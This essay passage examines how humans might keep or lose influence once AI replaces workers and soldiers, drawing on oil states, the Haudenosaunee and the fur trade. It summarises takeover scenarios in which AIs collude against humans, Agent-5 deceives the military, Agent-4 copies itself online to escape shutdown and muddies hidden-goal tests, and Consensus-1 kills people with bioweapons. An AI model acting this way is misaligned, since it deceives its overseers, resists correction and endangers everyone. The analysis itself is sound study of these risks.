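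Mass armies depended on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato, examined the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It concluded that railways made it possible to move and supply enormous armies, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both cut their top tax rates sharply in the 1980s. Their citizens kept the vote and most of the welfare state, which is some evidence that rights can outlast the need for soldiers that helped produce them. But both governments still relied largely on taxes from people's work.

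### When machines do the work and the fighting

AI could remove the need for workers and soldiers at the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future this way even if no AI ever tried to seize power. According to the paper, economies, states and other large social systems now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. The paper argues that these systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

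Third, as AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want. Fourth, these systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AIs may be better at pursuing those rewards. Fifth, failures in one system spread to others. For instance, a company that earns its money from AI can use that money to influence legislation, and favourable laws then increase its earnings. Sixth, as a result, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

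Kulveit and colleagues, like Tilly, emphasise that states need taxes, labour and soldiers. A government funded by AI output would lose little revenue if its people became poor or ill. It would also have less to fear from them. In February 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison refused to keep firing at demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar fell within days. An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that governments could then dismiss mass protests more easily.

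Competition would speed up the change. A state that kept people in jobs that AI did better would fall behind its rivals, so even a government that wanted to keep its citizens useful would be under pressure to replace them. In the Europe Tilly described, the same pressure forced rulers to bargain with their people, because nothing could substitute for those people. Tilly thought that many states that became independent after 1945 had escaped some of that bargaining, because their rulers got weapons and training from abroad and built strong armies without making many concessions at home.

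The weakest part of the argument is the inference that people who lose their usefulness will also lose their influence. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. AI powers would have no similar reason to identify with humans, but a human government might keep its commitments to citizens long after it stopped needing their work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes and political crises while governments still needed people's cooperation, giving people a chance to bargain before they lost the power to do so.

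### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future state funded by AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. A government that depends on taxes gains from having healthy, educated citizens because they earn more. A rentier government gets little of that return, and many such governments have neglected their people. Drago and Laine expect states and companies with AI that replaces labour to have an even stronger incentive to neglect people, because an oil state still needs some people to run its economy.

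The evidence on oil states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money let their governments tax lightly, buy support and pay for repression. Such comparisons cannot easily rule out that an older feature of a country, such as weak institutions, left it both undemocratic and dependent on oil.

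In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from resources grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries, mainly in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder democracy after the nationalisations. If they are right, who collects the income matters more than whether a country has the resource. A government that hosted data centres but taxed them lightly would still need its citizens' taxes.

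Norway, the usual exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and its voters decided how to use the money. In Oman, the sultan spent little of the first oil income on his people and faced a rebellion in the south. His son deposed him in 1970 with British help, then fought the rebels while building schools, hospitals and roads. Voters in Norway and rebels in Oman gave rulers a reason to share money that the people had not earned for them. Human citizens of an AI-rich state might keep that kind of influence for some time, but subjects of an AI power with its own army would have no votes and little hope of a successful revolt.

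The comparison with oil also understates the problem for humans. An oilfield keeps producing income with fairly little effort from its owner, who can give some of it to the public without much risk. An AI power with close rivals would have to keep spending on chips and research to avoid falling behind, and spending on people would leave less money for that.

### Trading with AIs instead of fighting them

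Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein make the main case that humans' usefulness could continue to protect them in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start with AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from those of their owners. Under present law, a company may shut down or retrain such an AI as it likes. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to act sooner.

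Salib and Goldstein model this as a game that humans and AIs play once. Each side either attacks or ignores the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Both therefore attack, and each receives a payoff of 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000.

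A contract not to fight would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would work on its own. Humans would give something up by granting it and gain nothing in return, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that courts could enforce, such as trading computing power for a vaccine.

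In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal that both carry out. If one side cheats, a court makes it pay and both end up with 2, so cheating doesn't pay. A gain of 3 is tiny beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but deals can continue indefinitely while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001. The choice between attacking and trading for a long time then looks like this:

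| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still by attacking if it expects an attack. The two sides therefore need to reassure each other, and Salib and Goldstein think humans could do this by granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in these cases expected the other to have nothing left to sell.

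That expectation can undo the result. Salib and Goldstein treat later gains as worth as much as immediate ones, and write that discounting them would generally just require more deals. But suppose that after each deal there is a chance *h* that trade will end for good. The expected number of deals is then 1/*h* and the expected gain is 3/*h*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06%, or about 20% a year at one deal a day. If the risk is higher, an attack is worth more than trade, however long trade might last. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any version of the model will have a threshold of this kind.

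A known end date would be worse, because both sides would attack on the first day. On the last day, attacking a trading partner would bring 5,000 and a deal only 3, so both sides would attack. On the day before, each side would know that waiting would bring 3 from a deal and then 1,000 from the mutual attack, so each would prefer to attack at once. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Salib and Goldstein accept in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Their argument therefore requires both that AIs want human labour for a long period and that neither side can foresee when that period will end.

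### Would AIs keep hiring people?

AIs would at first want things that humans already own, such as computers, but humans can sell each of these only once. After that, trade would depend on human labor. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume. They argue that trade could continue after that advantage runs out because of comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse than you at a job can be worthwhile if you have a better use for your own time.

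In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers even if it were better than people at everything, because maintenance would take effort away from finding primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by doing its own repairs.

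But Alice hires Betty because there is only one Alice. An AI can run in many places at once, and each new copy needs only computing power. Critics of the argument add that engineers could design a cheap, specialised AI for each task and mass-produce these workers like any other good. Theories of trade between countries usually assume that the number of workers is fixed or grows slowly.

Salib and Goldstein answer that copies still need chips and electricity, and that one of these will run short. If chips are scarce, an AI that repairs its own servers uses up chip time it wants to compute primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI would do better to hire them for the repairs and pay them in goods it can easily make. If electricity is scarce, the argument fails, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently. The AI would then have a reason to take over the world's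 power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

This is a good answer to the claim that copying must end all trade, but trade could continue at wages too low to live on. Suppose a repair takes a person one hour or an AI two hours of chip time, and an hour of chip time is worth $10 to the AI in other uses. Ignoring the cost of the robot, the AI would pay a person up to $20. If better software cut the chip time to six minutes, the AI would pay at most $1, or $10 if better mathematics had meanwhile made an hour of chip time worth $100. Wages would depend on whether chip time gained value faster than the AI learned to use less of it. Salib and Goldstein stress the rising value and their critics the falling need, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

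Horses are a discouraging precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules at their peak around the First World War, and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough in 1960, but on most farms the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping the horse. Unlike horses, humans own property and can learn new trades, which could give them much more time, but these advantages would not permanently keep the value of human work above the cost of supporting a person.

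A shortage of chips would also encourage AIs to make more of them, and chip factories and data centres need land and energy. A chip shortage, which helps humans, could therefore lead to a shortage of land and energy, which harms them. Salib and Goldstein point out that a very capable AI might instead build fusion reactors and make energy plentiful. They claim only that human labour might keep its value for much longer than people assume.

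They also suggest ways to extend that period. The law could forbid AIs from improving at tasks where people still had the advantage, and a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked could ensure that an attack still harmed them. But their model treats all AIs as one player. If there were several AI powers, one that obeyed the ban might fall behind one that ignored it, and each might hope that a rival would bear most of the damage from lost chips.

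### Useful under rivalry, settlement and victory

Rival AI powers would compete for useful people, as Brandenburg competed for French Protestants, and a power that treated its workers badly would lose some of them. Useful people would probably survive and keep what they earned, and they might win some self-government if they could strike together or move to another power. People whom no power needed would gain nothing from this competition. The competition would also shorten the time that human workers were useful, because the first power to replace these slower workers would gain an advantage. A power that feared it would soon be defeated would care little about the long-term profits of trade.

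A settlement among AI powers would remove the need for human soldiers and could end the bidding for human workers. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of England's people, labourers could demand much higher pay, and in 1351 Parliament ordered wages back to pre-plague levels. Many employers paid more anyway because they needed the workers. AI powers that kept agreements better could make such a limit hold. The powers might also break promises they had made to humans during the conflict. During the First World War, in which more than a million Indians served overseas, Britain promised India gradual self-government. In 1919 it gave elected Indian ministers limited powers in the provinces, but also extended its wartime power to detain people without trial. Humans who were still useful would most likely survive a settlement, but with lower pay and less say over how they lived.

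If one AI power won, humans would lose any protection that depended on a rival, but their usefulness could still protect their lives. The model with a single AI player fits this case in one respect, because a winner short of chips would still gain by having people do its repairs. But the model also assumes that courts can rule against the AI and that humans can inflict losses on an attacker, and a winner might leave neither check in place. With no other employer available, people could expect little more than what kept them fit to work, and their possessions and self-government would depend on the winner's wishes. If machines then became cheaper than feeding people, human usefulness would no longer give the winner a reason to keep them alive.

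## Humans as clients of an AI patron

Unlike subjects, who live under their rulers whether or not they have agreed to it, clients can at least threaten to leave the patron that protects them. Humans with an AI patron would not need to match its strength, nor would they need a law that protected everyone. But they would have to keep offering something valuable enough to earn its protection, such as loyalty, information, votes or help in a war.

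In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. People depend on someone more when they strongly want what that person controls, and less when they can easily get it elsewhere. A client therefore has leverage if its patron values what it provides and cannot easily replace it. The client has more leverage if a second patron would take it in, or if dropping it would harm its current patron.

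Suppose a client's help is worth 4 units to its patron. The client would do the patron 6 units of harm if it worked for a rival, and could still do 1 unit if it worked for nobody. While the rival exists, keeping the client is worth up to 10 to the patron. Once the rival is gone, keeping a client that is just as strong and loyal as before is worth 5, or only 1 if its help was useful only against the rival.

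### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now upstate New York: the Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas. The French held Canada to their north, and the English held the colony of New York to their east. In the 1690s the league sided with England in a war against France and its native allies, and the war went badly. By one English count, the league's warriors fell from about 2,550 in 1689 to 1,230 in 1698. England made peace with France in 1697 and left the Haudenosaunee to end their own war.

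They did so in the summer of 1701 with two settlements. In Montreal they made peace with France and more than thirty native nations, and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. In Albany they gave the English king a deed to a huge hunting territory around the Great Lakes and asked him to protect it for them. They had already lost much of this land to France's allies, so they gave up little by signing the deed, but England could use it to dispute French claims.

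For the next half-century neither the British nor the French could risk driving the Haudenosaunee to the other side, because Haudenosaunee country lay across the routes between New York, Canada and the Great Lakes. Both empires gave them gunpowder, cloth and other presents. In the 1750s Peter Wraxall, New York's secretary for Indian affairs, wrote that preserving the balance between the British and the French was "the great ruling Principle of the Modern Indian Politics". Siamese diplomats later tried something similar when they hinted at a French protectorate, but the Haudenosaunee had warriors whom both empires feared.

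Threatening to leave worked best when war was near. In 1753 the Mohawk leader Hendrick, angry about colonists' land frauds, told the governor of New York that the alliance with Britain was broken. The British government ordered the colonies to meet the Haudenosaunee and repair it, and they tried to at Albany in 1754. Even there, agents from Pennsylvania and Connecticut got more land deeds from some of the Haudenosaunee delegates.

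In 1759, when Britain was winning its last war with France in North America, hundreds of Haudenosaunee warriors helped it capture the French fort at Niagara. Canada surrendered the next year. In 1763 France gave up nearly all its remaining claims east of the Mississippi, so the Haudenosaunee had helped remove the only power competing with Britain for their friendship.

Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, saw no need to keep paying for it, so he cut the presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 many Senecas joined nations further west in a war against the British, and together they captured most of the smaller British forts beyond the mountains. Britain then resumed giving presents and tried to keep settlers off the western lands. Amherst was right that the league had lost its alternative patron, but he badly underestimated the consequences of dropping native allies altogether.

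### Britain's allies in the treaties of 1783 and 1814

The American Revolution gave the Haudenosaunee two rival patrons again and split them. Most Mohawks, Senecas, Cayugas and Onondagas eventually sided with Britain, while most Oneidas and Tuscaroras sided with the Americans. In 1779 an American army burned about forty Haudenosaunee towns and their crops.

In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain accepted a border through the Great Lakes that put most of the land of its allies in the Haudenosaunee league inside the United States. The treaty did not mention them. Allan Maclean, who commanded the British fort at Niagara, reported that they could not believe the king would give away what was not his. The next year, American commissioners took hostages and made the league give up its claims further west. Britain compensated its Haudenosaunee allies with land on the Grand River in Canada.

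The Oneidas had chosen the winning side, and the United States promised that they would keep their land. New York State nevertheless bought most of it within a few years, and the Oneidas still disputed the legality of those purchases two centuries later. By 1920 they held 32 acres in the state. After winning the war they had helped to fight, the United States had little reason to confront New York on their behalf.

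But Britain and the United States were still rivals. Britain kept several forts on American soil and supplied native nations that were fighting the Americans in the Ohio country. To keep the Haudenosaunee out of that war, the United States made the Treaty of Canandaigua with them in 1794. The treaty acknowledged their title to land in New York and gave the Senecas back some of the land the United States had taken ten years earlier. The league had recovered some leverage because it could again join the Americans' opponents.

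In the War of 1812 many native nations again fought for Britain, some of them in a confederacy led by the Shawnee Tecumseh, who died in battle in 1813. When peace talks opened at Ghent in August 1814, the British delegates demanded a permanent native territory between the United States and Canada. The Americans refused, and Britain, which had been fighting France for most of twenty years, dropped the demand.

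The delegates settled on Article IX instead. In it the United States promised to end its wars with native nations and restore "all the possessions, rights, and privileges" they had held in 1811, if they stopped fighting too. Britain made a matching promise, and no native nation signed the treaty.

The United States made peace with most of these nations in 1815 but returned very little land. The Creeks, in the south, had lost more than 20 million acres in a treaty that General Andrew Jackson imposed on them a few months before Ghent. Edward Nicolls, a British officer who had fought alongside some of them, argued that Article IX entitled them to recover the land, and he took one of their leaders to London to make the case. The British government would not pursue the claim because it did not want to risk another war with the United States to enforce the article.

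*The Middle Ground* (1991), by the historian Richard White, describes how Europeans and native peoples around the Great Lakes accommodated one another while neither could impose its will. His account ends in 1815, when Britain and the United States stopped competing for native allies. The Haudenosaunee likewise had leverage only while their possible patrons were rivals, and the patrons ended that rivalry in settlements that the league had no part in making. The league's own strength softened the loss in 1763, but the league was much weaker after 1783.

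### What humans could offer

Humans could exchange their labour for an AI patron's support for as long as AIs needed it. They also have some things to offer because existing institutions give weight only to human decisions.

The deed of 1701 was useful to England as evidence against France. A human owner's signature transferring legal title could help an AI power in the same way if a rival respected human titles or human courts could still enforce them. The signature would become less valuable once the AI powers agreed among themselves how to divide the property. After selling a title, humans would be relying on the buyer's gratitude for any further support.

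An AI that depended on a government for electricity or legal rights would want voters' support for as long as elections decided who controlled those things. But an AI that was good at persuasion might win votes without giving voters anything in return.

**Consent.** Governments can allow an AI power to run on their computers, build factories or take over part of their defence. Their permission is most valuable while the AI is too weak to proceed without it, and some kinds of permission help the AI become strong enough to do so. For example, a country that let an AI run its army would have few permissions left that the AI still needed.

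**Legitimacy.** People often willingly obey a ruler they consider rightful. Legitimacy could keep its value longest, because it can remain useful after one side has won. From 1192 the military rulers of Japan, the shoguns, took their title from an emperor who had almost no army. Each new dynasty of shoguns found the emperor's appointment useful. In the sixteenth century the imperial family was so poor that one emperor waited ten years for his enthronement ceremony, but the family survived and returned to the centre of politics in 1868.

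AI powers might similarly want human approval because people obey whoever has it, or because it helps the AIs settle disputes among themselves. The first reason would disappear if human obedience stopped mattering. The second could last longer, but the AIs would need only a small human institution for that, just as the shoguns needed only the imperial family. That institution would be just as useful to them if everyone else lost their vote or their land.

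### A deal between the patrons

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario with two endings. In the ending where the AI race continues, the American company OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-5, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent has DeepCent-2. Humans officially own and command both, but in practice American leaders come to depend on Agent-5 for advice and protection, and give it computing power, permits and trust in return.

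Early in 2028 the two AIs find that their goals differ from each other's and from humans', and they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each government gives its AI more control to protect itself from the other country. The Haudenosaunee got better terms by exploiting a rivalry between their patrons, whereas in the scenario the AI patrons gain control because their clients fear a rival.

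In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The countries believe it will want both nations to flourish, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. The AIs don't have to trust each other because the replacement happens gradually. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, 30% of its own infrastructure would already be running a system loyal to the treaty, and it would have to fight that system as well as its opponent.

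For a while people live very well, with a generous income and cures for most diseases. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones governments set aside for it, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons.

The scenario illustrates how two patrons might settle at their clients' expense, but it is not evidence that they would. AI 2027 acknowledges that it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any human. The deal is also one of its weaker points. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman when the two systems reach the deal, and Agent-5 soon becomes far more intelligent than any person. With that lead, Agent-5 might prefer to wait and win outright.

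DeepCent-2 could still bargain if it had a great power's armed forces behind it. The humans who supplied those forces would then have strengthened their patron in a negotiation that gained them nothing, much as Tecumseh's warriors strengthened Britain.

### When people have different patrons

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published early in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, describes another scenario, in which humans divide among several patrons. An AI called Agent-4 has goals opposed to those of humans. After the United States orders its shutdown, it releases copies of itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that America wants to turn them into permanent client states, and that they can unplug it whenever they like.

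The United States makes a competing offer. Countries that let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4 will share 15% of America's AI computing power and get access to Elara-3, an American AI that does care about people. The closest allies also get limited voting rights over the most important decisions. A client hopes for this kind of bidding. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil, Russia and Iran, reject the offer because it would leave them dependent on the United States, and start using Agent-4.

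After that, each group's protector is a danger to the other group. Countries that rely on Agent-4 put it in charge of weapons because they fear America, and in December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 privately. The three agree that Elara-3 will get Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 another quarter, and Deep-2 half. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two tell their governments only about an arms treaty. In later decades the United States overthrows China's government and other authoritarian regimes that had trusted those two AIs.

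The governments with the wrong patron could not have protected themselves just by bargaining harder, because they did not know what their patron was negotiating. They could have asked other humans, but by then those humans were their enemies. The Haudenosaunee were in a similar position during the American Revolution. At Oriskany in 1777, Oneidas fighting for the Americans faced Mohawks and Senecas fighting for the British, and the league could no longer threaten either patron with the loss of all its nations' support.

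Kokotajlo thought events moved a little too fast and the outcome was a little too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The scenario's author was surprised that the ending came out so close to the slower ending of AI 2027, but acknowledged borrowing the idea of a jointly built successor from it. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that real AIs would make such a deal.

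### An AI that cares about its people

The people whom Elara-3 represents keep a quarter of space whether or not they do anything for it in return. The client analogy is too pessimistic for them, because an AI built to care about people would not abandon them when their votes or signatures lost their value. They would be more like children with a good guardian, who have little leverage and might not need any.

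Humans could still lose a great deal if their AI patron had to bargain with AIs that cared less about them. A patron that cares about people is safer for them, but it is also easier to threaten. Agent-4 and Deep-2 demand more than their strength would justify because they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is reluctant to risk losing everything. Together they get three-quarters of space, even though they would probably have lost a war.

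Humans' position also depends on whom the AI cares about. Elara-3 holds its share for the United States and its allies. An AI devoted to the citizens of one country, or the owners of one company, could treat everyone else as Britain treated France's native allies.

People would also have trouble telling whether their AI patron cared about them or protected them for gain, because either kind will treat them well while they are valuable. The difference would become clear only after a settlement, when it might be too late to change patrons. In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for hidden goals, and Agent-4 confuses the results enough that human scientists cannot be sure how to interpret them.

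### Experiments with AI representatives

Researchers have begun to test how people fare when AI agents bargain for them. These experiments provide evidence on whether people with weaker agents do worse and whether they notice. The agents had no goals of their own to pursue at their users' expense, so the results cannot show whether an AI patron would abandon its clients.

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an AI interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without consulting them. Each participant had a budget of $100. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based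 on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. After the study, participants exchanged the goods from one of the Opus-only runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse. In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

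The participants mostly failed to notice the price gaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items with colleagues, so the price gaps may not carry over to other markets.

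A simulation without human participants gave similar results for larger purchases. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. When a strong model bought from a weak one, the seller received 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid about 2% more. One small model agreed to pay more than its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for the study's strong model.

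A person's skill may matter as well as the model's. For *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and depended on who wrote the instructions. The economists call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025). Anthropic found less evidence that such skill matters. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

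Watching an agent at work may not reveal how good it is. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents opened with more aggressive offers and made smaller concessions when their user was present. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% when the user was absent. One agent called a target "non-negotiable" after its user had said it was not a hard minimum. These tactics had little relation to how good a deal the user got. A client who judged an AI patron by how fiercely it argued in front of him could likewise misjudge how well it served him.

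Better agents can also benefit people who don't use them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. When some players let an AI trade for them, it proposed better exchanges for everyone, and players who were not using it gained 21.6% more. But all the players had access to the same AI, and the game left plenty of room for trades that helped both sides. In the simulation, the two sides haggled over the price of a single item, so a better price for one was a worse price for the other.

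*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that other researchers have proposed for unequal agents: everyone could have access to a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials so that they dealt only with others of similar ability. Both remedies need a government or a market operator that can impose rules on the strongest agents. AI powers that had outgrown human control would have no such authority above them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that patterns of use will be much harder to change once they are entrenched.

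### What clients could expect

While AI powers were rivals, humans with something to offer could do better as clients than in most of the other positions, though people with nothing to offer would have no patron. The Haudenosaunee kept their lives, most of their land and their own government for half a century between two empires. Patrons often don't want to run their clients' affairs, so human communities might govern themselves too. They would do best if they stayed united and kept a second patron available. If they divided among hostile patrons, they could end up fighting one another.

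A settlement between the AI powers would take away most of this leverage. Humans might get a promise like Article IX, but they would have nobody to enforce it. They would probably lose valuable possessions first, and then their self-government wherever it got in the AI powers' way. Their survival would depend on how much trouble they could still cause and how much the AI powers would give up by leaving them alone. People with an AI that cared about them would keep whatever that AI could win for them in the negotiations.

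If one AI power defeated the rest, the losers' clients would have to hope that the winner wanted something from them. The winner's clients would be only a little safer if it had protected them for gain. The Oneidas, for example, sided with the Americans in the Revolutionary War and still lost most of their land afterward. An AI that cared about people could let them live, keep what they owned and govern themselves, but only the people it cared about could count on this.

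## Humans as a contested resource or territory

In the last of the five positions, the AI powers compete for humans as a resource, or for the land, energy and matter that humans occupy or use. Unlike clients, who can withhold their help, or workers, who can sometimes strike, humans in this position cannot influence the contest. The powers may end it by dividing what they want, as European powers did with Poland and Africa. Until then, their rivalry can have two opposite effects. Each power may hurry to take as much as it can before the others do (depletion), or the powers may make a place so dangerous for one another that none of them enters it, leaving whatever lives there alone (refuge).

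The best measurements of both effects come from wild animals in North America. The comparison is relevant because the animals' fate depended on what rival hunters and traders stood to gain or lose, as the fate of humans would depend on what rival AI systems stood to gain or lose.

### Beaver on Hudson Bay

European hatters made their best felt from beaver wool. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English company given a royal charter in 1670, waited at coastal posts for Native traders to bring pelts, while French traders went inland to meet the hunters. *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis, 1993) examines what happened to the beaver around three of the Company's posts between 1700 and 1763.

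The Company had recorded the pelts it bought each year, but nobody had counted the beaver, so Carlos and Lewis combined those records with modern estimates of how fast beaver multiply. In their model, a population of *X* beaver grows in a year by *aX* − *bX*², minus the number hunters take. Here *a* is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room, and *b* is *a* divided by the largest population the region can feed. Growth before hunting is highest when the population is half that maximum. Suppose the region could feed 100,000 beaver and *a* were 0.3. A population of 50,000 would grow by 7,500 a year, and hunters could take that many indefinitely. A population of 25,000 would grow by 5,625, so hunters who went on taking 7,500 would eventually wipe it out.

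Around Fort Albany and York Factory, the simulated beaver population stayed close to its most productive level until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level. The decline followed a rise in the prices paid to hunters. At Fort Albany, an index of the goods hunters received for their furs stayed near 70 from 1713 until 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the area and it jumped to 81. At York Factory, prices jumped in 1738, the year he opened a post in its hinterland. Hunters responded by trapping more, but Fort Albany's purchases later fell from nearly 23,000 pelts a year in 1748 and 1749 to fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and 3,600 in 1770.

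Beaver prices were also rising in Europe, so the hunters might have trapped more even without the French. The third post, Churchill, had no French competition, which helps separate the effect of competition from that of prices. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, found that the Company paid hunters there little more when European prices rose, and that the beaver were not depleted. In the earlier simulation, beaver numbers declined at Churchill too, but not because of overhunting. Three posts are a small sample, and the population figures depend on the growth rates Carlos and Lewis chose.

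Custom allowed outsiders to kill beaver for food on another group's land, so a hunter who spared an animal might lose it to someone else. Without that risk, higher prices would not necessarily have led to overhunting.

The rivalry between the French and the English depleted the beaver but benefited the hunters, who played the two sides off against each other, much as the Haudenosaunee did, and spent their higher earnings on more luxuries. Competition among AI powers could put humans in the position of the hunters or of the beaver, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that the powers compete.

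### Clearing the Snake River country

The Hudson's Bay Company wanted to destroy the beaver in the Snake River country, around what is now southern Idaho, though it had no such wish on Hudson Bay. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1818 that citizens of both could use the disputed Oregon Country, which included this area. The Company expected the United States to get the land south of the Columbia River eventually, and it wanted to keep American trappers away from its richer beaver grounds further north. *Clearing the Country* (Ott, 1997) describes how the Company set out to create a "fur desert" that no American would find worth crossing.

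George Simpson, the Company's governor in the region, wrote in his journal that the country was a rich preserve of beaver, which "for political reasons we should endeavor to destroy as fast as possible" (quoted in Ott's later article, *“Ruining” the Rivers in the Snake Country*). The Company's trappers took 4,500 beaver in the 1823–24 season and about 35,000 by 1841. By 1834 the average catch had fallen to 665 a year.

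Peter Skene Ogden, who led most of the early expeditions, saw that trapping in spring killed females about to give birth. He wrote that the Company would do better to trap only in the autumn if it did not hold the country "by so slight a tenure". In 1841 Simpson still opposed letting the beaver recover, because the animals would attract Americans. Ott points out that the policy would have made no sense on land the Company held without dispute.

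The Hudson's Bay Company wanted to keep the beaver from the Americans, much as Britain wanted to keep France out of central Siam. Keeping France out protected central Siam because Britain wanted it to stay as it was, but the Company killed the beaver because that was the cheapest way to keep them from the Americans. Similarly, if an AI power wrecked power stations to keep them from a rival, the people who relied on them would suffer even if no AI wished them harm. The Company's policy did discourage American trappers, but American farmers came anyway because they wanted the land. In 1846 Britain gave up its claim to everything south of the 49th parallel except Vancouver Island.

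### Game between warring peoples

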